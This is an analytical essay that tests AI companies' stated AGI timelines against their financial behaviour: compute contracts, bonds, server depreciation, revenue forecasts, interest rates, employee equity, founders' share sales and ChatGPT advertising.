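A company's decision to keep or give up the right to cancel could separate believers from doubters, if the company had a real choice. Suppose a supplier charges $10 billion a year for capacity and offers a $1 billion discount to a buyer who gives up that right. A buyer who sees a 5 percent chance of not needing the capacity expects to lose $0.5 billion a year by giving up the right, and should take the discount. If the buyer instead sees a 30 percent chance, the expected loss is $3 billion, and the buyer should refuse.

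By this reasoning, Anthropic's non-cancelable contracts suggest that it is confident about demand. But the prospectus doesn't show whether Google, Amazon or Microsoft offered anything more flexible. In a shortage, they could have insisted on fixed payments, particularly from a young company. A company could also be confident about demand without expecting transformative AI, for example because it believes programmers will keep paying for coding software.

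An early start date is stronger evidence of urgency if the company paid extra for it. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced several gigawatts of Google chips that would come online from 2027. A month later it made a deal with SpaceX for capacity that began almost immediately. If SpaceX charged far more than Google, Anthropic must have placed a high value on getting the capacity sooner. An outsider would need the price per chip in both deals to check this, and would still have to work out how much of the urgency came from research and how much from a backlog of paying customers.

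Options may be the best test, because Amodei's bankruptcy argument does not apply to them. Anthropic might, for example, pay $5 billion now for the right, but not the duty, to rent a large amount of extra computing power in 2028 at today's price. If demand exploded, the option would be worth $50 billion. Otherwise Anthropic would lose only the $5 billion, which it could easily survive. Its leaders should buy the option if they saw a 30 percent chance of such demand, but not if they saw a 5 percent chance.

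Anthropic has done something like this with its buildings. It says its strategy is to secure data center space early "while deferring larger accelerator investments", meaning that it orders the chips later. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic buys computing power 12 to 18 months before the capacity becomes available, while some leases last 20 years. If transformative AI arrives early, Anthropic will have buildings ready to fill with chips. However, rent on an empty building costs much more than a typical option. Any fast-growing cloud company might also plan the same way.

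The lead time also means Anthropic has not yet had to make the decisions that would test Amodei's longer forecast. He told Patel it was hard to see the industry not earning trillions of dollars a year before 2030. If Anthropic earned a third of $2 trillion and still spent 58 cents of each dollar on computing, it would need about $390 billion of it a year, more than three times what it has committed to on average for 2028 to 2030. It can still order the rest in 2027 and 2028. If it has not done so by the end of 2028, even though suppliers had capacity to sell and lenders were willing to finance it, fear of bankruptcy will be a much poorer explanation than it was in February 2026.

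## Borrowing, equipment lifetimes and revenue forecasts

A company that borrows money is implicitly predicting that it can repay the debt. It also has to assume in its accounts how many years its servers will last, and its investors usually want to know what it expects to earn several years from now. Outsiders can compare the debt, the assumed server lifetimes and the forecasts with what the company's leaders say about AGI.

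### Debt due in 2126

In February 2026 Alphabet sold a £1 billion bond that it does not have to repay for 100 years, although Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, expected AGI around 2030. City AM's *Google's 100-year bond 'plays into' AI bubble fears* reports that no technology company had sold a bond this long since the 1990s. Investors placed £9.5 billion of orders for Alphabet's bond, which pays about 6 percent a year, only 0.7 percentage points more than the yield on the British government's 30-year debt.

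Repaying the £1 billion in 2126 adds almost nothing to the cost of Alphabet's 100-year bond, because £3 million invested today at 6 percent interest would grow to £1 billion in a century. In effect, Alphabet has agreed to pay £60 million a year. The first 30 years of interest make up 83 percent of the bond's present value, so a 100-year bond isn't much more of a bet on the distant future than a 30-year one.

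The fixed interest rate matters more. If rates on such debt rose to 10 percent, the bond's market value would fall to about £600 million, and Alphabet would be paying far less than new borrowers. At 3 percent, the bond would be worth about £1.95 billion, and Alphabet would be paying more than new borrowers. Many economists think expectations of rapid growth push interest rates up. A company that agrees, and also expects AI to multiply its income, should be glad to borrow at 6 percent for a century.

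But a company with no opinion about AGI might sell the same bond, because pension funds and insurers have to make payments for decades and like to lend for long periods. The bond is at most slight evidence of what Alphabet believes, and if anything it suggests short timelines. It also raised only about $1.4 billion, while Alphabet planned to spend up to $185 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Google's borrowing binge*).

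The lenders' behavior is harder to reconcile with a belief that AGI will arrive in 2030. Someone who expected AI to transform the economy within a few years should want much more than 6 percent interest. An executive at the insurer Phoenix Group told City AM that a century was far beyond "any realistic forecasting horizon", which suggests that the lenders were not thinking about AGI at all.

### How long a server lasts

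When a company buys servers, it subtracts their cost from its profits gradually, over the years it expects to use them. Accountants call this depreciation. Suppose a company spends $60 billion on servers. If it expects them to last six years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. A five-year life raises this to $12 billion, and a three-year life to $20 billion. The company has paid the same cash in every case, but a shorter life lowers its reported profits in the early years.

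Changing the estimate partway through has a larger effect. Suppose the company decides after two years that the servers will last four years in total instead of six. It must then record the remaining $40 billion of cost over two years, so the yearly cost doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion.

The table gives the lives that four large buyers stated in their 2025 filings. Companies review these estimates regularly, so later filings may differ.

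| Company | Assumed life of servers | Last change by then |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Lengthened from 4 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Up to 6 years | Lengthened from 4 in 2022 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | Lengthened from 5 in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some, 6 for others | Shortened from 6 for some in January 2025 |

Amazon said it had shortened the estimated useful life of some servers because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened its estimate in the same month, and expected this to reduce its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Both estimates could be right, because Amazon rents servers to customers who may want the newest chips, while Meta can move old ones to less demanding work.

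Rapid AI progress could make old chips either less valuable or more valuable. For example, a server that earns $10,000 in its first year and costs $2,000 a year to run would stop covering its running costs after a little over two years if better chips halved the price of computing every year. It would last four and a half years if the price fell by 30 percent a year, and 15 years if the price fell by 10 percent a year, though it would probably break before then. Faster progress in chip design therefore shortens a server's useful life. But better AI models let the same chip do more valuable work, and the shortage that Dylan Patel described in August was already starting to push prices up.

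A six-year life doesn't contradict Hassabis's forecast. If AGI arrives in spring 2029, Alphabet's books will still carry about 60 percent of the cost of a server bought today. This would be a mistake only if AGI made old chips nearly worthless, in which case Alphabet would have to write off the rest at once. Longer lives also raise reported profits, which gives companies an ordinary reason to prefer them. Amazon's decision is better evidence because it lowered profits, but it suggests only that Amazon expected chips to improve quickly, which many people expect without believing in AGI.

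The most useful check may be the one Carbon Tracker applied to oil companies. It would catch a company that depreciates a chip over six years in its accounts but whose managers assume it will last three when they decide whether to buy it. An outsider would need internal documents to find this out, but the company's accounting firm could ask.

### What OpenAI tells investors it will earn

OpenAI's forecasts to investors have leaked repeatedly. By April 2025 it was projecting $129 billion of revenue for 2029, up from less than $4 billion in 2024. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called this projection "fantasy". Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, reported that documents from that summer forecast revenue of about $200 billion in 2030. They also forecast an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028,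 roughly three-quarters of that year's revenue, which implies revenue of about $100 billion.

OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 then kept rising. In February 2026 it was more than $280 billion, according to *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026), and The Information later gave the figure as $284 billion. The presentation that Stan dates to July raised it to $350 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*.

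Skeptics of short timelines argue that even these figures are too low for a company that expects AGI, because revenue from AI that could do most paid work should be in the trillions of dollars. Revenue of $350 billion would make OpenAI one of the world's largest technology companies, but it is less than half a percent of the world economy.

The strength of this argument depends on whether OpenAI is forecasting its average or its most likely revenue. Suppose its leaders see a 30 percent chance that AI will transform the economy in time for OpenAI to earn $2 trillion in 2030, and otherwise expect $350 billion. The average is $845 billion, but the most likely outcome is $350 billion, which is the figure a business plan would normally use. So the forecast is hard to reconcile with the leaders' beliefs only if they think AI will probably have transformed the economy soon enough to show up in OpenAI's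 revenue by 2030. Even Amodei's estimates imply only about an even chance of trillions in revenue for the industry by early 2031.

Defenders of OpenAI's sincerity also reply that investors would not believe a higher revenue forecast. Some evidence supports this. The Information reports that the short seller Jim Chanos suggested the existing projections were "just guesses". On a podcast described by Fortune (2025), Altman hinted at faster growth than the forecasts showed, and Nadella said that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen. Anthropic's plans were also too cautious. In early 2025, its most optimistic revenue projection for 2027 was $34.5 billion, and its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 alone was about $33.3 billion.

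But if OpenAI adjusts its revenue forecasts to what investors will accept, it may do the same with its predictions about AGI. An auditor who accepts this reply should treat the revenue forecast as almost no evidence in either direction.

The sources of the revenue may be more informative than the total. Of the $284 billion forecast for 2030, $102 billion (36 percent) was to come from advertising in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had only started testing that February. A company that expected to sell the work of millions of AI workers would probably expect a smaller share from advertising. However, finance staff can project sales of an existing product more easily than sales of one that nobody has built.

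OpenAI's spending plans look more ambitious than its revenue forecasts. The July presentation projected $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030 and $856 billion of spending on computing power and infrastructure, so these costs alone would exceed revenue. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion of cash over the period, down from $305 billion in a May forecast. Investors can get that money back only if OpenAI becomes very profitable after 2030.

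### Growth without a precedent

These forecasts look low for a company that expects AGI, but they are very high by the standards of other companies. The research group Epoch AI found only seven US companies in the past fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within a decade, according to The Decoder. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, while OpenAI's 2025 plan required it to do this in about three.

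Past records have been a poor guide. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in August, tracks the companies' run rates, meaning recent revenue extended over a full year. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated by comparison, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

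OpenAI's plan assumes that this growth will slow. Its revenue would have to grow about 77 percent a year to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, compared with the 200 percent OpenAI had just achieved. You and Bye describe slowing growth as the natural expectation for a maturing technology, and OpenAI's finance staff seem to have planned for one. If the leading AI companies instead kept tripling their revenue every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

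The slowdown may have come early. OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had expected, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Two months of flat revenue is weak evidence about 2030, and customers who disliked one model may come back for the next.

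### Interest rates and what investors expect

If investors would not believe a higher forecast, their skepticism should be visible in financial markets. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates are the best place to look. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief should raise real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. In the simplest model,

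r = ρ + g / σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how strongly people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and a risk of extinction raises it. The term σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years when interest rates change. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real rate of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, gives a real rate of 31 percent.

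These rates apply if everyone is certain about future growth. Suppose investors see some chance of growth staying at 1 percent for five years and then jumping to 30 percent for the next five. With the same values of ρ and σ, a 10 percent chance of this raises the ten-year real rate only from 2.0 to 2.8 percent, while a 50 percent chance raises it to 6.6 percent. In this model, low rates are strong evidence that investors don't think transformation within five years is likely, but investors could still give it a 10 percent chance.

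In the post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, still discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations have not shown up in interest rates.

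Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and rates with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to precede faster growth. They also list exceptions to this link. If AI makes people's future incomes more uncertain, they may save more as a precaution, which pushes rates down. If AI creates goods that people want as much as today's, extra income stays valuable, so people still have a reason to save.

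The economist Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that expecting transformative AI raises interest rates before it arrives. But in his later model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero while growth rises from 2 to 11 percent. This could happen if AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more.

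### How bonds moved when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests how investors react to AI news. The July 2026 version examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

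To see whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance alone would produce changes this extreme about 4 percent of the time. For a window of 30 days, the figure is 13 percent, which is too high to rule out luck.

They then used forecasts from the website Metaculus to judge whether each release was good or bad news about the speed of AI progress. Yields clearly fell around the 17 releases where the typical forecast date for general AI moved earlier, and changed little around the other 13, where it moved later.

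The pattern holds when Andrews and Farboodi drop any single release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But 16 of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, so with the longer windows, a typical trading day that year fell within the windows of several releases. They use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but few days outside any window were left for comparison.

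The fall in yields is the most puzzling result, since the simplest model predicts that good news about AI should raise them. Taken literally, that model implies that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction by about 0.1 points. Neither seems a natural response to faster AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations, including Maresca's. AI may enrich wealthy people who save most of their gains, or faster growth may make US government debt safer, although the price of insurance against a US default showed no strong pattern.

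Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. That seems right, but if good news about AI can push yields either up or down, nobody can infer from yields when transformative AI will arrive. Their result also complicates the case for Alphabet's century bond, because a company that expected AI news to lower yields would do better to wait before borrowing.

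### When lenders and leaders disagree

Even if we read the bond market perfectly, we would learn only what investors believe. AI company leaders may believe something different, either because they are better informed or because they are simply more excited.

Investors' beliefs affect what these leaders can afford to do. Suppose a company wants to borrow $10 billion for a year, and its leaders are 95 percent sure they can repay it. Lenders can earn 5 percent elsewhere without risk. If they see only a 70 percent chance of repayment, and expect to get nothing back otherwise, they have to charge 50 percent interest to match that return. The leaders might sensibly decide not to borrow, and to an outsider they would then seem unwilling to bet on their own forecast.

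OpenAI may face a milder version of this problem. Forlini reports that OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing the amount and the valuation it sought. It expects to burn $45 billion this year and has about $130 billion left. If it cuts its spending plans in 2027, a shortage of willing investors could explain the cut just as well as a loss of confidence in AGI could.

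When investors are enthusiastic, even leaders who doubt that AGI is near can borrow cheaply to build data centers, so observers are likely to mistake this borrowing for evidence that those leaders expect AGI soon.

OpenAI would reveal more about its beliefs if it sold shares at a much lower valuation to keep buying computing power at the planned rate. Leaders who expected only ordinary growth would be more likely to cut spending and wait for a better price.

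## Pay, share vesting and hiring

Employees also help finance AI companies, because they take much of their pay in shares that vest over several years. Someone who joins in December 2026 on the usual four-year schedule will receive the last of those shares in December 2030. Amodei's forecast gives about a 70 percent chance of a "country of geniuses" by then.

### What short timelines predict

By the constant-hazard formula used for computing contracts, someone with a median of 2 years should expect this share of a four-year grant to vest after transformative AI arrives:

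1 − [2 / (4 × 0.693)] × [1 − 2^(−4/2)] = 46%

For someone with a median of 20 years, the figure is 7 percent.

An employer that expects transformative AI soon should care most about who works for it during the next two years. We would expect it to pay heavily for those years, let shares vest faster and hire fewer people who need long training. But it also has a reason to keep vesting slow, since employees normally lose their unvested shares when they quit or are dismissed. A company that expects AI to do an engineer's job in 2028 could grant shares that vest over four years, dismiss the engineer after two and keep half the shares. The engineer has more reason than the company to insist on faster vesting, so a vesting schedule depends on what employees expect and can demand, as well as on what the leaders believe.

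Employees who expect AGI soon could reasonably either hold their shares or sell them. One who thinks the company will build AGI in 2028 and grow enormously rich should hold, but one who expects AGI the same year and thinks AI may kill everyone, or make goods so cheap that savings hardly matter, should sell and spend or donate the money now.

### Shorter waits for the first shares

Technology companies usually make new employees wait a year before any shares vest, a rule known as a cliff. The cliff avoids giving stock to people who leave quickly or don't work out (HR Grapevine, 2025). At the end of the year, the first 25 percent vests at once (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*).

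OpenAI cut its vesting cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was dropping the cliff. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) notes. OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing they would lose their jobs before getting any shares, according to Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025).

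Removing a vesting cliff brings forward only the shares from the first months. If shares vest evenly after the cliff, someone whose median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2 years away expects 49 percent of a four-year grant to vest after it arrives if the cliff is one year, 47 percent if it is six months and 46 percent if there is no cliff. A two-year schedule would lower this to 28 percent, so a company worried that AGI would arrive before shares vested would shorten the whole schedule. Before ChatGPT existed, Google and Meta had already stopped making most new employees wait a year for their first shares. OpenAI's change is therefore almost no evidence about its timeline, and Walker's explanation that OpenAI was competing with other laboratories for engineers seems sufficient.

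OpenAI's bonuses fit short timelines better. Particle News' *OpenAI scraps vesting cliff for new hires to retain AI talent* reports that the company had discussed a bonus of $1.5 million over two years for employees. It also puts OpenAI's projected stock pay for 2025 at about $6 billion, nearly half of that year's revenue. But a company that only feared losing staff to Meta would also offer bonuses to keep them for the next two years.

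| Company | Date | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Wait for first shares cut from 12 months to 6 |
| xAI | Summer 2025 | A similar change |
| Meta | Summer 2025 | One offer of about $250 million over four years |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | No wait for first shares |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Staff can sell 10% of their locked-up shares at once, and another 35% after the 2026 results |

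### Meta's offers and what became of them

In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers for a new superintelligence lab. The New York Times reported that one of them, a 24-year-old, accepted about $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year. Equal annual payments would have been $62.5 million, so the offer was weighted toward the first year, as we would expect under short timelines.

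The size of the offers is easier to explain without AGI. Meta spent about $70 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. A researcher who costs $62.5 million a year is worth hiring if they make that spending 0.1 percent more productive, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060. A company with fewer chips would gain less from the same researcher, so it should offer less.

Some of the recruits did not stay long. Two went back to OpenAI within weeks. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that a researcher whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion left Meta in September 2026, after one year. If a quarter of the package had vested by then, the researcher gave up about $750 million. That is a costly signal, but its meaning is hard to determine. The researcher may have thought another laboratory would reach AGI first, cared little about a second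 fortune, or expected to miss targets on which much of the package depended.

The departure also shows why the headline value of a Meta pay package is a poor measure of the company's commitment. Meta owes the full amount only if the person stays and meets any conditions, much as Anthropic owes SpaceX the full $45 billion only if neither side gives notice.

### Anthropic's share awards

Anthropic's pay bill was $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Kabir calculates is $106,920 per employee each month. Share awards from earlier years are worth far more. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that staff held about 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price of $83, the options were worth about $144 billion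 and the other awards about $91 billion.

*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees, an average of $44 million each. Early staff hold much more than recent recruits. Cameron cites an estimate that about 600 early employees each have more than $100 million.

People this rich can afford to leave, and losing them would hurt most if the next two years were decisive. Technology companies routinely warn investors that they depend on key staff, so such warnings are weak evidence about timelines. Mowshowitz titled one part of his reading of Anthropic's prospectus "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People", after the slogan OpenAI's employees used when the board dismissed Altman. If Anthropic's plan to use AI to build better AI succeeds by 2028, the company should need most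 of its researchers much less by then. A company that expected this would therefore offer its best researchers generous new grants that vest by 2028, whereas one that expected to need them for decades would spread the grants over longer periods.

### Why believers sell shares

In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. They sold about 64 percent of the $10.3 billion that OpenAI had authorized. Some commentators took the shortfall as a sign of confidence, and it may be one. But the $10.3 billion was a limit on sales, not the total value of the employees' shares, so they may have sold a much smaller percentage of their holdings.

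Anthropic also let staff sell shares in 2025. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a buyback in which people who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to 20 percent of their shares, for at most $2 million each. The price valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. The company was worth about 18 times as much at its public offering, so those who sold missed a large gain, although new shares had diluted the old ones in between.

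But it was reasonable even for an optimist. Merton's model, which gave the benchmark for Vanguard's investors, shows why. Suppose an AI company's shares have a standard deviation of 60 percent a year, three times that of the stock market, so the variance is 0.36. Take a safe rate of 4 percent and the same risk aversion of 4. An employee who expects the shares to return 50 percent a year should then hold

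(0.50 − 0.04) / (4 × 0.36) = 32%

of their wealth in them and sell the rest. To keep everything in the company, the employee would have to expect a return of 148 percent a year. These figures ignore taxes, which discourage selling, but they also ignore the employee's salary and unvested shares, which already depend on the same company.

Employees who hold on to their company's shares risk seeing them lose value. This happened recently to staff at Cerebras, which makes AI chips, when its shares fell sharply in the six months after its public offering, as Pau writes in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

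Most of Anthropic's staff have not yet been free to choose whether to sell their shares. Banks usually require a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for some time after an offering, because selling many shares at once could lower the price. Anthropic's lock-up and similar agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including some that staff and lenders have yet to receive, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Employees, former employees, and directors and officers other than the founders could together sell up to 315 million shares from the first day of trading. These early sales were capped at 10 percent of the group's locked-up securities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

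Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) points out that ordinary employees don't have to report their trades, so nobody outside the company knows how many shares they sold. Many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). The fact that a typical employee still holds 90 percent of their shares is therefore not evidence of faith in AGI.

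The next release, after the 2026 results, would be more informative if Anthropic surveyed its staff or published totals by department. Researchers see new models before sales staff do. If researchers kept many more of their shares than sales staff of similar wealth and age, that would suggest the researchers had seen something encouraging, though it could as easily be a good product as approaching AGI.

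### The founders' sale and their pledges

Anthropic's seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million. In *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, Tangermann (2026) suggests that they "saw the writing on the wall" but concedes that nobody can determine their motives.

The number of shares each founder sold suggests a more ordinary explanation. That number multiplied by $74, the middle of the price range that Anthropic proposed on November 10, is almost exactly $250 million. The founders seem to have agreed to raise the same round sum each and accepted any extra from a higher final price. They kept about 98.6 percent of their shares, so if they expected the price to collapse, they did very little to protect themselves. The shares dipped below the final price of $83 within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45 percent above it, and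 each founder had missed out on about $126 million by selling.

A founder who doubted the company's prospects might have wanted to sell far more but held back because a larger sale would alarm buyers. A better test comes in about May 2027, when founders will be allowed to sell 29 percent of their holdings, according to Novaknown. At $83 a share, that would be about $5.7 billion each. Even large sales then would be ambiguous, since the founders have said they will give most of their money away.

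The founders' pledges to give away 80 percent of their shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price. The filing calls the pledges voluntary and not legally binding, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. The founders can also withdraw them, according to the headline of Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The pledges therefore place almost no legal constraint on the founders, although a founder who publicly broke one would lose some reputation.

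The timing of the gifts could reveal more than their size. Suppose a founder sees an even chance that AI will transform the world within two years, after which donations would do no good. Waiting two years makes sense only if the shares would at least double in value if that doesn't happen. A founder who expected money to do more good after AGI, because it could pay for millions of AI researchers to work on neglected diseases, should wait in any case. Giving quickly is therefore evidence about two beliefs together, when the founder expects transformative AI and how much good they expect money to do afterward. The ten-year computing contract is also evidence about two beliefs together.

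Anthropic matches some employee donations at up to three to one, which gives employees an extra incentive to donate. At the top rate, a researcher who gives $1 million directs $4 million to charity. The gift is good evidence that the researcher wants to help, but because the match is so large, it is very little evidence of what the researcher thinks money will be worth in 2029.

### Musk's ten-year awards

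In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a share award for Elon Musk worth up to about $1 trillion. He gets all of it only if Tesla's market value reaches $8.5 trillion, and he must stay at least seven and a half years to own any of the shares outright. SpaceX has also given him an award that reportedly depends on a permanent settlement of a million people on Mars. Two months after the Tesla vote, Musk forecast at Davos that AI would be smarter than any one person by 2027 at the latest.

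Someone whose median forecast for transformative AI was 2 years away would see a 93 percent chance of it arriving before the Tesla shares vest, and Musk's forecast was bolder than that. This looks like the sharpest mismatch in any of the pay packages, but it's weak evidence against his sincerity. Boards proposed the awards, and Tesla's board wanted to keep Musk from spending his time on other companies. Tesla's targets include a million robots, a goal that would seem easier to reach to someone who expected rapid AI progress. Musk also told investors in October 2025 that he wanted enough votes to keep his influence once Tesla had built a "robot army". Someone who thought such robots were decades away would have less reason to worry about who controlled them.

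Shareholders seem to be using the awards to pay for Musk's presence and his reputation with other investors, and they may want those even if AI can run a factory. The awards could therefore make sense for a company that shared his forecast, though they would make little sense if they paid only for work that AI could do by 2028.

### Hiring people to work with AI that writes code

Amodei has said that AI writes 90 percent of the code at Anthropic, but the company keeps hiring. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up from just over 800 in the spring of 2025, so it grew roughly fourfold a year. In 2023, when AI could write much less of Anthropic's code, the company grew from 85 people to 300, and OpenAI grew from 375 to 770, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. The Financial Times reported in March 2026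 that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of the year.

Critics see a contradiction here, but the number of people a company needs depends on two things:

staff needed = amount of work × human hours per unit of work

If AI cuts the human hours per project by 80 percent, a company with five times as many projects needs the same staff as before, and one with ten times as many needs twice the staff. Between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue per employee rose from about $0.5 million to $3.2 million. Much of this revenue pays for computing, so the increase overstates how much more each person gets done. Still, Anthropic employs far fewer than the roughly 36,000 people it would now need at its early 2025 revenue per employee.

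Automating most tasks can also make the remaining ones more valuable. A poor decision about what to build used to waste a week of one engineer's coding. When the engineer directs dozens of AI agents instead, it can waste a great deal of computing power, so the company has more reason to pay for good judgment. New customers also bring work that nobody has automated yet, such as negotiating contracts or answering regulators.

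This explanation no longer holds once AI can do the remaining tasks too. If a company expects that within two years, it still makes sense to hire people who become useful quickly, but the company should hesitate to hire those who need long training. The effect is smaller than one might expect. Suppose an experienced engineer becomes useful after 3 months and a new graduate after 18, and both stay for four years. The table shows how many useful years the company can expect from each before transformative AI arrives.

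| Median arrival | Experienced engineer | New graduate | Graduate's years as a share of the engineer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.9 | 1.0 | 52% |
| 20 years | 3.5 | 2.3 | 65% |

Short timelines make hiring a graduate less worthwhile, but a lower salary could offset this. A company might also prefer graduates who learned to program with AI from the start.

Job postings would be a better test than total headcount of whether a company's hiring fits its forecasts about AGI, because they usually state how much experience a job requires. An auditor could compare the share of entry-level openings at Anthropic with the share at software companies whose leaders have made no forecast about AGI. Both would have access to similar coding tools, so a difference would be less likely to come from what AI can already do. Postings are an imperfect measure of hiring, since one posting may lead to twenty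 hires or none.

Even rapid hiring commits a company to very little. An employer in California can usually dismiss people at will, and their unvested shares return to the company. Anthropic could lay off half its staff within months if AI made them unnecessary, but it would still have to pay Google for computing power until 2033.

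## Product plans and research goals

In January 2026, the week after OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Demis Hassabis at Davos. Kantrowitz repeated a joke that AI companies must be nowhere close to AGI if their business model is advertising. Hassabis took it seriously and called advertisements "tells". He said that Sam Altman and others were claiming that AGI was around the corner, so "why would you bother with ads then?" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*).

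### The case against advertising

Newport had made a fuller version of the argument a few months earlier, soon after OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI videos. In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, Newport wrote that a company that expected its technology to run large parts of the economy very soon would not be "seeking to make a quick buck" from ads beside fake videos. It also would not consider offering adults AI-generated erotica, as Altman had just done. Newport concluded that OpenAI had discovered its invention was not powerful enough to transform the world on its own.

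The strongest version of the argument is about what OpenAI gives up. Chips, good engineers and executives' attention are scarce, and they are worth more to a company that thinks the next two years will decide who builds AGI. Such a company should hesitate to use any of them for joke videos, even profitable ones.

### What the ads have earned

OpenAI launched its ad platform in February 2026 to help cover its AI costs, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* that advertisers could buy ads only in the United States in April, but in 63 countries by September 24. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* announced an expansion to 89 countries on October 21.

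Ad revenue also grew quickly, reaching a run rate of $1 billion a year by August 31, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The rate rose to $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, finance chief Sarah Friar said in remarks covered by EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last figure may not hold, because Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year. Either way, ads bring in roughly 4 to 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

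### Four replies

Ads will not pay for much of OpenAI's computing power soon, though defenders of the company's sincerity can reply that this is what the ads are for. The Oracle contract alone costs an average of $60 billion a year. To reach the $102 billion that OpenAI has projected for 2030, ad revenue would have to grow nearly threefold a year. On that path, it would total about $155 billion from 2027 to 2030, but only about $6.5 billion of that, or 4 percent, would arrive by the end of March 2028, when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

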